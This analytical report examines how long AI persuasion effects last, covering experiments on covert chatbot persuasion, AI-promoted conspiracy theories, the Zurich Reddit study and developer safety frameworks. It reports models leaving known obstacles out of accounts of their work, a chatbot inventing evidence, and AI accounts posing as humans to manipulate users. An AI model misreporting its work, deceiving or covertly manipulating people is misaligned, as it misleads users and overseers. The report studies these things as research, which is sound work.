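An action, like a detainee's statement, is good evidence of a changed belief if it is much more common among people who have changed their minds than among those who haven't. This is more likely when the action takes effort or sacrifice, is unprompted, comes some time after the persuasion, and is hard to explain in any other way.

When an action is harder to take, taking it is better evidence that someone holds a belief, but not taking it is weaker evidence that they don't. Suppose a chatbot convinces half of its users that a charity does good work. If 80% of the convinced users and 40% of the others give it £1 from a bonus, 67% of the donors are convinced. If 20% of the convinced users and 2% of the others give £50 of their own money, 91% of the donors are convinced, but four out of five convinced users don't donate.

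In the donation and petition experiments, the opportunity to act appeared on the screen just after someone had urged participants to take it, so some may have acted to please whoever asked. A person who looks up the charity a month later and sets up a regular payment, without being prompted, is more likely to be acting out of conviction. Researchers rarely see such actions, because they would need the charity's records and the participants' consent to use them.

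Waiting to measure behavior gives a good mood or a feeling of obligation time to wear off, but it also allows other influences to affect what people do. By the time someone votes, she has seen advertisements and talked with her family. Even with random assignment, these influences can hide a small effect.

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that answered questions about California ballot measures in the weeks before the November 2024 election. Compared with the official voter guide, it had no clear effect on whether or how 1,463 participants said they had voted. This isn't surprising, because the chatbot was neutral, but the study could also have missed the effect of a persuasive one. With about 730 people in each group and an evenly divided vote, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 7 percentage points. That is more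 than twice the effect that Lin and colleagues found on intentions to vote for Harris right after a conversation.

Even a costly, delayed action may have a cause other than a changed belief. A released prisoner may stay out of trouble because the police are watching, and a parent may book a vaccination because of a reminder. A neutral control group doesn't rule this out, since the reminder is part of what the treatment group received. It helps to look separately at people who opposed the action beforehand, because they had no earlier belief in favor of it to act on, though they could still be giving in to pressure.

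| Outcome | AI's effect | Costly | Unprompted | Delayed | Hard to explain otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First gift to Save the Children | +21.3 pp | Slightly | No | No | No |
| New gift to Save the Children | None detected | Slightly | No | 4.5 months | Partly |
| Petition signature | +12.8 and +19.7 pp | Slightly | No | No | No |
| Investing a bonus after talking with Gemini | Increase | Slightly | No | No | No |
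| Product choices after talking with the whale | +0.66 out of 4 | No | No | 2 months, with a repeat session | No |
| HPV vaccination or booking | +5.3 pp | Yes | Partly | Up to 2 weeks | No |
| Vote after using a neutral chatbot | None detected | Slightly | Mostly | Up to 4 weeks | Partly |

None of these outcomes passes all four tests. Getting vaccinated demanded the most of people, but because parents' willingness did not rise, the vaccinations are better evidence that the chatbot helped people act than that it changed their minds. The researchers detected no effect on the new gift to Save the Children, which would have been more informative about belief than the first gift because any awkwardness about refusing had months to pass. The only effect in the table that researchers detected after months was on people's choice of products, which they did not have to buy.

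## Do effects found in experiments carry over to everyday use of AI?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. People who use chatbots at home pick the subject themselves, and few choose to argue about topics like tax policy. A chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade people had far less effect than one that addressed the subject directly. But people also keep returning to chatbots, and repeated conversations could sustain an effect that would otherwise fade.

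### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to use either a custom chatbot or an unmodified one. The custom chatbot covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Some people with the unmodified chatbot also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

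Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which equals 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

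The covert effect may even be zero. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce it. Even at the top of the range this margin allows, the covert effect would be only a third of the open one.

Secrecy is unlikely to be why the covert chatbot had so little effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people moved half as far when they had read the chatbot's instructions, so hiding its aim should have helped. A more likely reason is that an open conversation is entirely about the policy, while a covert chatbot has to wait for the user to mention it. If a covert exchange worked as well as an open conversation and its effect never faded, an effect of 0.034 would imply that about 9% of users had one. But the policy may instead have come up often,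 with the chatbot adding only a remark or two each time, or the chatbot may have persuaded many people who later returned to their earlier views.

These explanations have different implications for persistence, and we can't distinguish between them using the average effect. To calculate retention, we would need to know how often the policy came up for each user and how long before the final survey. A user who heard the argument in the first week had seven weeks to drift back, while one who heard it in the eighth week had hardly any time. The result shows that covert persuasion achieved little under these conditions, but we can't use it to estimate how fast the effects fade.

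If people gave their opinions right after the open conversation, 0.36 is its immediate effect. If that effect faded as it did in Britain, where about 40% remained after one month and 14% after five to ten months, it would fall to 0.14 and then to 0.05. An effect of 0.05 is not much larger than the covert effect of 0.034, though the covert effect might also shrink once people stopped using the chatbot.

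### From an experimental effect to a real one

Kalla's result supports an argument that Kalla had helped to develop a year earlier. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Survey experiments test only acceptance, because the researchers make sure that everyone receives the message. To estimate the lasting effect on a whole population, we can multiply three quantities:

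$$\text{Lasting effect} = \text{immediate effect} \times \text{share exposed} \times \text{retention}$$

In one of their experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase (38%) remained five weeks later. On a scale that averaged three questions, 57% of the increase remained, so the choice of question alone can substantially change measured retention.

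To find out how many people would talk with such a chatbot, Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The lasting effect among everyone who saw the ad would then be:

$$13 \times 0.0088 \times 0.38 \approx 0.04 \text{ points}$$

Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. This estimate is generous because it counts everyone persuaded to support a policy as a vote won.

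A more persuasive chatbot would raise the first number in the formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than ordinary campaign ads in a second experiment, but Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed the ads. Exposure still has more room to grow than the immediate effect. An effect of 13 points could grow less than eightfold before reaching the maximum of 100, while an exposure share of 0.9% could grow more than a hundredfold.

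Chen and colleagues also estimate that a chatbot costs a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption about how much of a video ad's effect in a survey experiment carries over to the real world. They asked 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%, but used the lowest answer, 1%. At 14%, an ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. They did not discount the chatbot's experimental effect at all. They acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot, since people who came from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, engaged with it more than people who came from Meta.

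The choice of issues can also inflate an experimental effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 policy positions from a pool of 688, mostly those on which AI had shifted people's views the most in an earlier study. A campaign can't choose its issues so freely, and its chatbot might refuse to argue for some positions. In 5 of 10 test runs, GPT-5.6-terra refused to argue for a flat tax that could cost poorer people more.

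### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he expects such bottlenecks to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future, whether people use it for good or ill.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 offered a partial test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes candidates who used chatbots to text voters, sometimes to change their minds. The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, but few voters wanted to talk to them. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour is far longer than the conversations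 in most experiments, so these voters may have been exposed to a lot of persuasion, but they were at most about one in 300 of those targeted.

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. AI-generated ads also differ from the conversations researchers have tested, which Tadepalli calls "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteered their attention.

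Reports of misuse have the opposite weakness. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions extremist groups that use AI to scale up recruitment, but cautions that such cases don't show how effective the influence is. A group can send far more messages without gaining members.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, Linch (2026) judges that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch also thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch counts building relationships and capturing attention as persuasion, but a ten-minute conversation on an assigned topic hardly tests either.

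### When people go to the chatbot

Millions of people in France consult a chatbot every day about their work, their daily arrangements and even their private lives, according to Badouard's *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (2026). A company that wanted to influence them through its own chatbot would already have their attention, whereas a campaign has to find an audience. The low response rates in the midterms are therefore weak evidence about this kind of influence.

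A chatbot can also change what people do without arguing against anything they believe. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave some of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation, and what it meant for their spending and saving, with an AI assistant. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts and their explanations of inflation stayed largely the same. A survey of beliefs would have missed most of this influence. Because the researchers arranged the conversations, the study doesn't show how often people would ask for such advice unprompted.

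People may also resist a chatbot less than they resist a person. In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking with another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

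Chen and colleagues found no such difference in their experiment on college tuition, where Claude was just as persuasive when it claimed to be human as when it identified itself as an AI. Any difference larger than about 0.07 points on a five-point scale is unlikely. The topics may explain the conflicting results, since most people care less about the best hour for exercise than about immigration. If so, Tomaino's finding applies better to everyday advice than to politics.

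Kalla's participants also chose their own topics, and the covert chatbot barely changed their opinions. This is good evidence that ordinary use does not give a chatbot great influence over opinions on a particular economic policy. It is weaker evidence about subjects that people raise every week, such as their money or health.

### How repeated conversations add up

Suppose that someone discusses the same policy with a persuasive chatbot once a month. Each conversation adds 10 points to her agreement, and 40% of whatever effect has built up survives until the next one. If $L_n$ is the total effect right after conversation $n$, then:

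$$L_n = 10 + 0.4\,L_{n-1}$$

| Conversation | Effect right after it | Effect just before the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| Many | 16.7 | 6.7 |

The effect stops growing when each conversation adds exactly as much as a month takes away. That happens at:

$$\frac{10}{1-0.4} \approx 16.7$$

From then on, her agreement with the policy stays about 7 to 17 points higher than it would have been without the chatbot, including on any election day, even though each conversation's effect is short-lived. If the conversations stopped, only about one point of that increase would remain after three months.

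The assumption that every conversation adds 10 points can't hold in general. With the same rate of fading, the effect would level off at about 49 points for weekly conversations and about 330 for daily ones. The scale has only 100 points, so additional conversations must add less at some point.

Research on news media suggests that the effect of each new exposure shrinks early. Levendusky found that a second round of partisan editorials moved people less than the first, and Lecheler and de Vreese found that repetition may add nothing. If each conversation added only 5 points, the effect would settle between about 3 and 8 points. A chatbot may lose less of its effect with repetition than an editorial does, since it can offer new arguments and answer objections the user has thought of since the last conversation.

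People's trust in chatbots may also change. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had been warned in a short message that it was biased against their party. A chatbot could therefore lose influence if politicians attack it as partisan or if users notice that it always takes the same side. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as people come to trust them and grow attached to them.

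Opposing arguments could cancel the effect. If a rival chatbot argued the other side equally well in the middle of every month, the user's agreement would swing about 6 points above and below its normal level, with no shift on average. Repetition gives one side a lasting advantage only if its arguments reach people more often or are better.

The assumption about fading may instead make the estimate too low, because the effects of a conversation probably fade more slowly after the first month. If 14% of each conversation's effect were permanent, and 30% of the rest survived each month, the total would reach about 29 points after twelve conversations and still be growing. Nobody has tested whether the effects of a year of conversations add up this way.

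Kalla's experiment comes closest to such a test. If users had held two open conversations, eight weeks and four weeks before the final survey, and 40% of the effect had survived each month, their attitudes should still have differed by:

$$0.36 \times (0.4^2 + 0.4) \approx 0.20 \text{ standard deviations}$$

The covert chatbot's effect was a sixth of that. Its arguments must have been less frequent or weaker than those in a monthly conversation, or their effects must have faded faster. Repetition could therefore matter a great deal to someone who often discusses a subject with a chatbot that always leans the same way, but Kalla's result suggests that few people use chatbots this way for economic policy.

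## Can lasting change be tested without leaving people misled?

To find out how long a false belief lasts after an AI has argued for it, researchers would have to leave people misled for weeks or months, which research ethics forbids in most cases. Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* include the American Psychological Association's rule that psychologists must explain any deception "as early as is feasible", preferably as soon as a person finishes taking part. After this explanation, called *debriefing*, participants know the claim was false, so researchers can't measure how long the belief would have lasted.

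This is probably one reason the long follow-ups of AI persuasion have dealt with true claims, as in the 2024 conspiracy study, or with policies on which neither side is plainly wrong. But much of the worry about AI persuasion is about falsehoods.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The best evidence on falsehoods comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), first released as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. It was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

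| AI | Participants | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall when told to argue against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 across four models | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Same experiment | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | Same experiment | 20.9 | 18.5 |
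| GPT-5.2 | Same experiment | −14.0 | — |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief about as much as it lowered it, but very large changes were more often toward doubt. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In about 15% of these conversations it didn't argue for the theory at all, and often argued against it. Even when it did promote the theory as instructed, it had 64% of the standard version's effect. It still raised belief somewhat, because a selection of true statements can support a false conclusion. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory regardless of its instructions.

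In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. When the AI argued for the theory, willingness to publish a supportive post rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and either increase could be due to chance.

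Changes in belief can't explain this difference, since belief had moved about equally in both directions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share when it might be false. If so, researchers who looked only at what people posted months later could miss many of the false beliefs that remained.

### Does the correction last?

Before leaving, all participants whose AI had been told to promote a theory read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. A second AI then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, the rebuttal lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

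The correction clearly worked at first, though some of the drop may be a demand effect, because participants had just confirmed that they had probably seen false claims. Costello and colleagues took their last measurement in the same session, so they can't say whether the correction lasted. A later survey of the same people would not show how long the false belief would have lasted by itself, because it would measure two effects at once:

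$$\text{Effect}(t) = \text{what remains of the falsehood} - \text{what remains of the correction}$$

If belief were back at its starting level after two months, the effects of the message and the correction might both have disappeared, or both might have shrunk to 5 points and cancelled out. The false belief could even return as a sleeper effect, since the correction comes after the message.

Studies of other misinformation show that the form of the correction matters. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that false claims about COVID-19 raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points, and that hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher after a standard debriefing. A better version gave people a detailed fact-check right after the survey questions and made them affirm that they had seen false information.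 It made their beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard version had no detectable effect on accuracy. The correction in the conspiracy experiments resembles the better version, but Clayton and colleagues didn't test whether its effect lasts either.

Two Irish studies followed people after a detailed debriefing. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, surveyed 1,547 people a week after showing them invented news stories about COVID-19 and correcting them. Participants rated the corrected stories 18.9 out of 100 for truth, slightly below the 22.1 they gave to invented stories they hadn't seen. But they were more likely to say they remembered the events in the corrected stories. Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020), in *Fool Me Twice*, found that six months later, 14% of debriefed participants "remembered" an invented scandal about campaign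 posters, compared with 21% of people new to the study.

These results are reassuring, but reading a short news story is very different from arguing with a chatbot. Neither study had a group that saw the stories without being corrected. Greene and Murphy were unwilling to let people leave misinformed during a pandemic, so they showed each person half of the false stories at the start and the other half a week later. This design can show whether a corrected story still affects people a week later, but not how long they would have believed an uncorrected one.

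The 2024 conspiracy study gives some reason to expect a chatbot's correction to last, since its debunking conversations were as effective after two months as on the first day. But the participants in that study had not just heard another AI argue the opposite.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the artificial setting of a survey by not telling people they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, according to Particle News' *University of Zurich halts AI study after Reddit experiment sparks legal action*. The AI tailored arguments to users' demographics. It also posed as people with relevant experience, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers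 Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

The comments earned 137 "deltas", or about one for every 13 comments. Users award a delta to a comment that has changed their view. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* describes the AI as reportedly three to six times more persuasive than humans.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They objected that users had not agreed to take part, and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against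 AI comments, but argued that the topic's "high societal importance" made the study crucial, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by its ethics committee's approval, though the lead researcher received a warning. The university later promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such studies. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

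The researchers were right that a survey can't show how people respond to AI when they don't know anyone is studying them. But a delta is a user's public acknowledgment, made at the time, that their opinion has changed, so it can't show whether the new opinion lasted. Users waited up to five months for an explanation, and those who had stopped reading the forum may never have received one. The experiment therefore had the ethical problems of a long deception but didn't measure lasting change.

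### Harmless and invented topics

A safer approach is to mislead people about something unimportant. In *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research*, Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2022) advise researchers to use fictional material or low-risk topics where they can. Tomaino's question about whether to exercise in the morning or the evening is one such topic, because a month of mistaken confidence about it would do little harm.

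But beliefs about harmless topics may behave differently. Clayton and colleagues found that standard debriefings worked fairly well on myths such as toilets flushing in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, but often failed on political falsehoods. Murphy and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which misinformation about the real world was harder to correct than misinformation about invented events. Harmless false beliefs might also fade faster because nobody repeats them, although they could last longer since they go unchallenged.

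### Delaying the correction

The psychologists' code allows researchers to wait until they have finished collecting data before correcting a deception, if the study can't be done without deception and its value justifies it. Researchers could tell volunteers in advance that an AI might mislead them and that they would learn the truth in a month. Costello and colleagues' consent form already warned that information in the study might be inaccurate.

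Researchers could then randomly assign some of the misled participants to be corrected immediately and others after a month. They could measure how much of the false belief remained by comparing the second group with people who had a neutral conversation. If the effect had fallen to 4 points and ratings had a standard deviation of 25, they would need about 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would mean leaving about 600 people misinformed for a month.

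Some participants would never return, as happens in any long follow-up. Researchers could send everyone the correction but couldn't make them read it. Participants might also act on the false belief in the meantime or pass it on to people who had not consented. Even a correction may not be enough if the false belief is about the participants themselves. Greene and colleagues cite a study by Miketta and Friese in which people's false impressions of themselves partly survived a debriefing and still affected them two weeks later.

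Advance warning also changes what the study measures, since people who expect to be misled may doubt the AI or look up its claims. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) describes economists' related concern that people who have been deceived once will expect tricks in later experiments. Delayed correction is therefore easiest to defend for harmless topics, where participants have little reason to check the claims and would lose little by believing them.

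### True claims in place of false ones

Researchers can follow people for as long as they like after an AI has convinced them of something true. GPT-4o's arguments for and against conspiracy theories had similar immediate effects, but the resulting beliefs may not last equally long, because people who look up a claim will usually find support for it if it is true and often find a rebuttal if it is false. Studies that use true claims may therefore overestimate how long false beliefs last, except among people whose friends or favorite websites keep repeating the falsehood.

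Harmless topics could help to correct for this. Suppose an AI's effect on belief in important true claims has a retention of 80% after a month, and that retention on harmless topics is 60% for true claims and 30% for false ones. If being false halves retention on important topics too, we would expect:

$$80\% \times \frac{30\%}{60\%} = 40\%$$

Nobody would have to be misled about anything important. But the estimate is accurate only if falsity matters equally for both kinds of topic, which is doubtful because people argue far more about vaccines than about when to exercise.

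In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) warn that even a debunking chatbot could strengthen the false beliefs of people who resist it.

### Simulated participants

Researchers can avoid misleading anyone by having an AI play the person being persuaded. The thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) used more than 135,000 such trials per model, partly to avoid exposing people to propaganda. The results are useful only if the simulated people change their minds the way real people do.

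Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system called PersuasionTrace in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. GPT-5 argued with human participants, who rated their agreement with a claim after each of its messages. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then partly reverted before the conversation ended.

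The researchers then built a simulated participant around a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked beliefs, each with a probability. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, one linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate arguments, the network adjusts the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

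Another language model judged how human the resulting conversations and ratings looked, from 0 to 100. The network scored 81, real people scored 80, and ordinary language models playing the same role scored about 64. These scores show that the simulation looks realistic to a language model, but they don't show that it predicts what people will believe.

In a more direct test, Moore and colleagues compared simulated outcomes with those of real people who started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both ordinary models. The researchers call this only a pilot result because it covers a single claim. The error, about 14 points out of 100, is also about as large as the whole effect of a persuasive chatbot.

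The network did have one clear advantage. Its ratings changed less when a persuader merely repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 gave it arguments, whereas the ordinary models' ratings changed more. A developer who tested a chatbot on ordinary models could therefore mistake repetition for skillful persuasion.

Simulations seem better at predicting averages. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a test on 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predictions of the average effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85 to 0.94. But *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated belief changes matched human ones only when the models started from realistic opinions.

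Nobody appears to have checked a simulator's predictions against what people believed weeks later, and Moore and colleagues leave durability to future work. Their network updates its simulated beliefs only when a new message arrives, so it would predict that the whole effect lasts through two months without messages. Researchers could add a rate of forgetting, but they would have to estimate it from follow-ups with people, and almost none exist for falsehoods that an AI has taught.

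## What do AI developers and governments measure now?

University researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have run the long follow-up studies of AI persuasion. As of December 2026, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own safety rules do not require anyone to measure how long a change of belief lasts, and neither does the European Union's code of practice for companies that build AI models.

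### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which severe dangers the company tests for, and the first version included persuasion. A model would reach the "Critical" threshold for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*). OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself.

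OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Decoder lists OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk, one of which is that the harm must be immediate or irreversible. Whether a mass change of belief is irreversible depends partly on how long it lasts and whether corrections work, so OpenAI can't properly apply this criterion to persuasion without evidence on persistence. Such evidence might still not lead OpenAI to restore persuasion as a tracked category, because a lasting two-point shift in support for a policy falls far short of severe harm.

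According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond too, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI.

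New laws in California and Europe have since led OpenAI to address the subject again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with those rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The framework defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring can catch an account that is producing propaganda, but it doesn't measure whether readers believed the propaganda or for how long.

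In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has the same three tracked categories.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model deceives users about coding work or a broken search tool. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. These tests check what the AI tells users but don't measure what users go on to believe.

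### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Under the current version, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions", and severe harm could reasonably follow.

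This wording covers repeated conversations, but it gives no figure for "substantially" and no period for which the change must last. A model that moved opinions by 20 points might reach the threshold whether the change lasted an afternoon or a year. Applying the threshold therefore takes a lot of judgment, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment.

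DeepMind recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, partly because it expects the harm to come relatively slowly. This suggests that duration matters, because if the harm takes months to arrive, the beliefs behind it have to last for months, or someone has to keep renewing them. DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory and may change it substantially.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive AI in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy but considered them too poorly understood to make commitments about, and has since revised the policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice, which requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation.

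### The EU's code of practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers the most advanced models. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behavior or beliefs, aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The definition emphasizes influence that occurs over several exchanges and that people can't detect.

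Signatories to the code must define measurable tiers for each risk, based on what models can do. They may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks the code names, which include manipulation. OpenAI's published framework has no tiers for manipulation, which seems to fall short of this rule. But the published framework is only a summary, and the full version OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office may contain them.

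The code has no rule about how long to follow people after a conversation. It gives 20 business days, including design time, as an example of an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. A company that spent two of those four weeks preparing a study would have at most two left for the follow-up.

Other parts of the code could support longer studies. The code lists persistent changes that are hard to reverse as one feature that can make a risk systemic, and nobody can judge whether a change persists from a survey on the same day. Evaluations must also be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Researchers have now surveyed people up to ten months after they talked with AI, so the AI Office could argue that a study of one session no longer meets that standard.

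### What the tests measure

Many of the tests that developers and researchers run don't measure whether anyone changes their mind. When OpenAI still tracked persuasion, it had models write replies to posts from r/ChangeMyView, the forum in the Zurich experiment, and asked people to grade how persuasive the replies were. The graders did not report whether their own opinions changed. In 2024, Anthropic measured opinion change by asking people how much they agreed with a claim before and after they read an argument written by a person or by Claude.

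OpenAI also had one model play a con artist who tried to talk another model into handing over money. The PersuasionTrace study found that people simulated by ordinary language models can be swayed more by bare repetition than by arguments, so a model that succeeds at OpenAI's test might still fail with real people.

Other tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people. Akbulut and colleagues mention PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks, and DarkBench, which tests for manipulative habits such as flattery and attempts to keep users coming back. These tests are useful because a model that reliably refuses can't do this kind of harm, but a model that complies may not be persuasive.

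| Test | Who responds to the AI | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for unethical persuasion | Nobody has to | Willingness to persuade |
| Counts of manipulative tactics | People or simulated users | Willingness to manipulate |
| Grades for written arguments | People judging the argument | How persuasive it seems |
| Agreement before and after reading | People | Immediate effect |
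| AI con artist | Another AI | Immediate effect on an AI |
| DeepMind's human studies | People | Immediate effect |
| UK AI Security Institute's follow-up | People | Lasting effect |

### DeepMind's human studies

The nine human studies by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind are the most detailed developer tests in the table. They covered public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 participants in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

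Participants rated an opinion or preference from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The others exchanged at least five messages each way with Gemini 3 Pro, which was pursuing a hidden goal. The researchers instructed it to use particular manipulative tactics with one group, and not to deceive people or invent information with the other. Participants then rated their opinion or preference again and decided whether to act on it, for example by donating part of their bonus. Finally, the researchers explained the deception in a video and used a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood.

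All of this happened in one session, so the studies measured only immediate effects. A later survey about the investment funds or health supplements would make little sense, since participants had learned that the researchers invented them. DeepMind could have asked participants about the policies a month later, although the debriefing might have weakened any effect.

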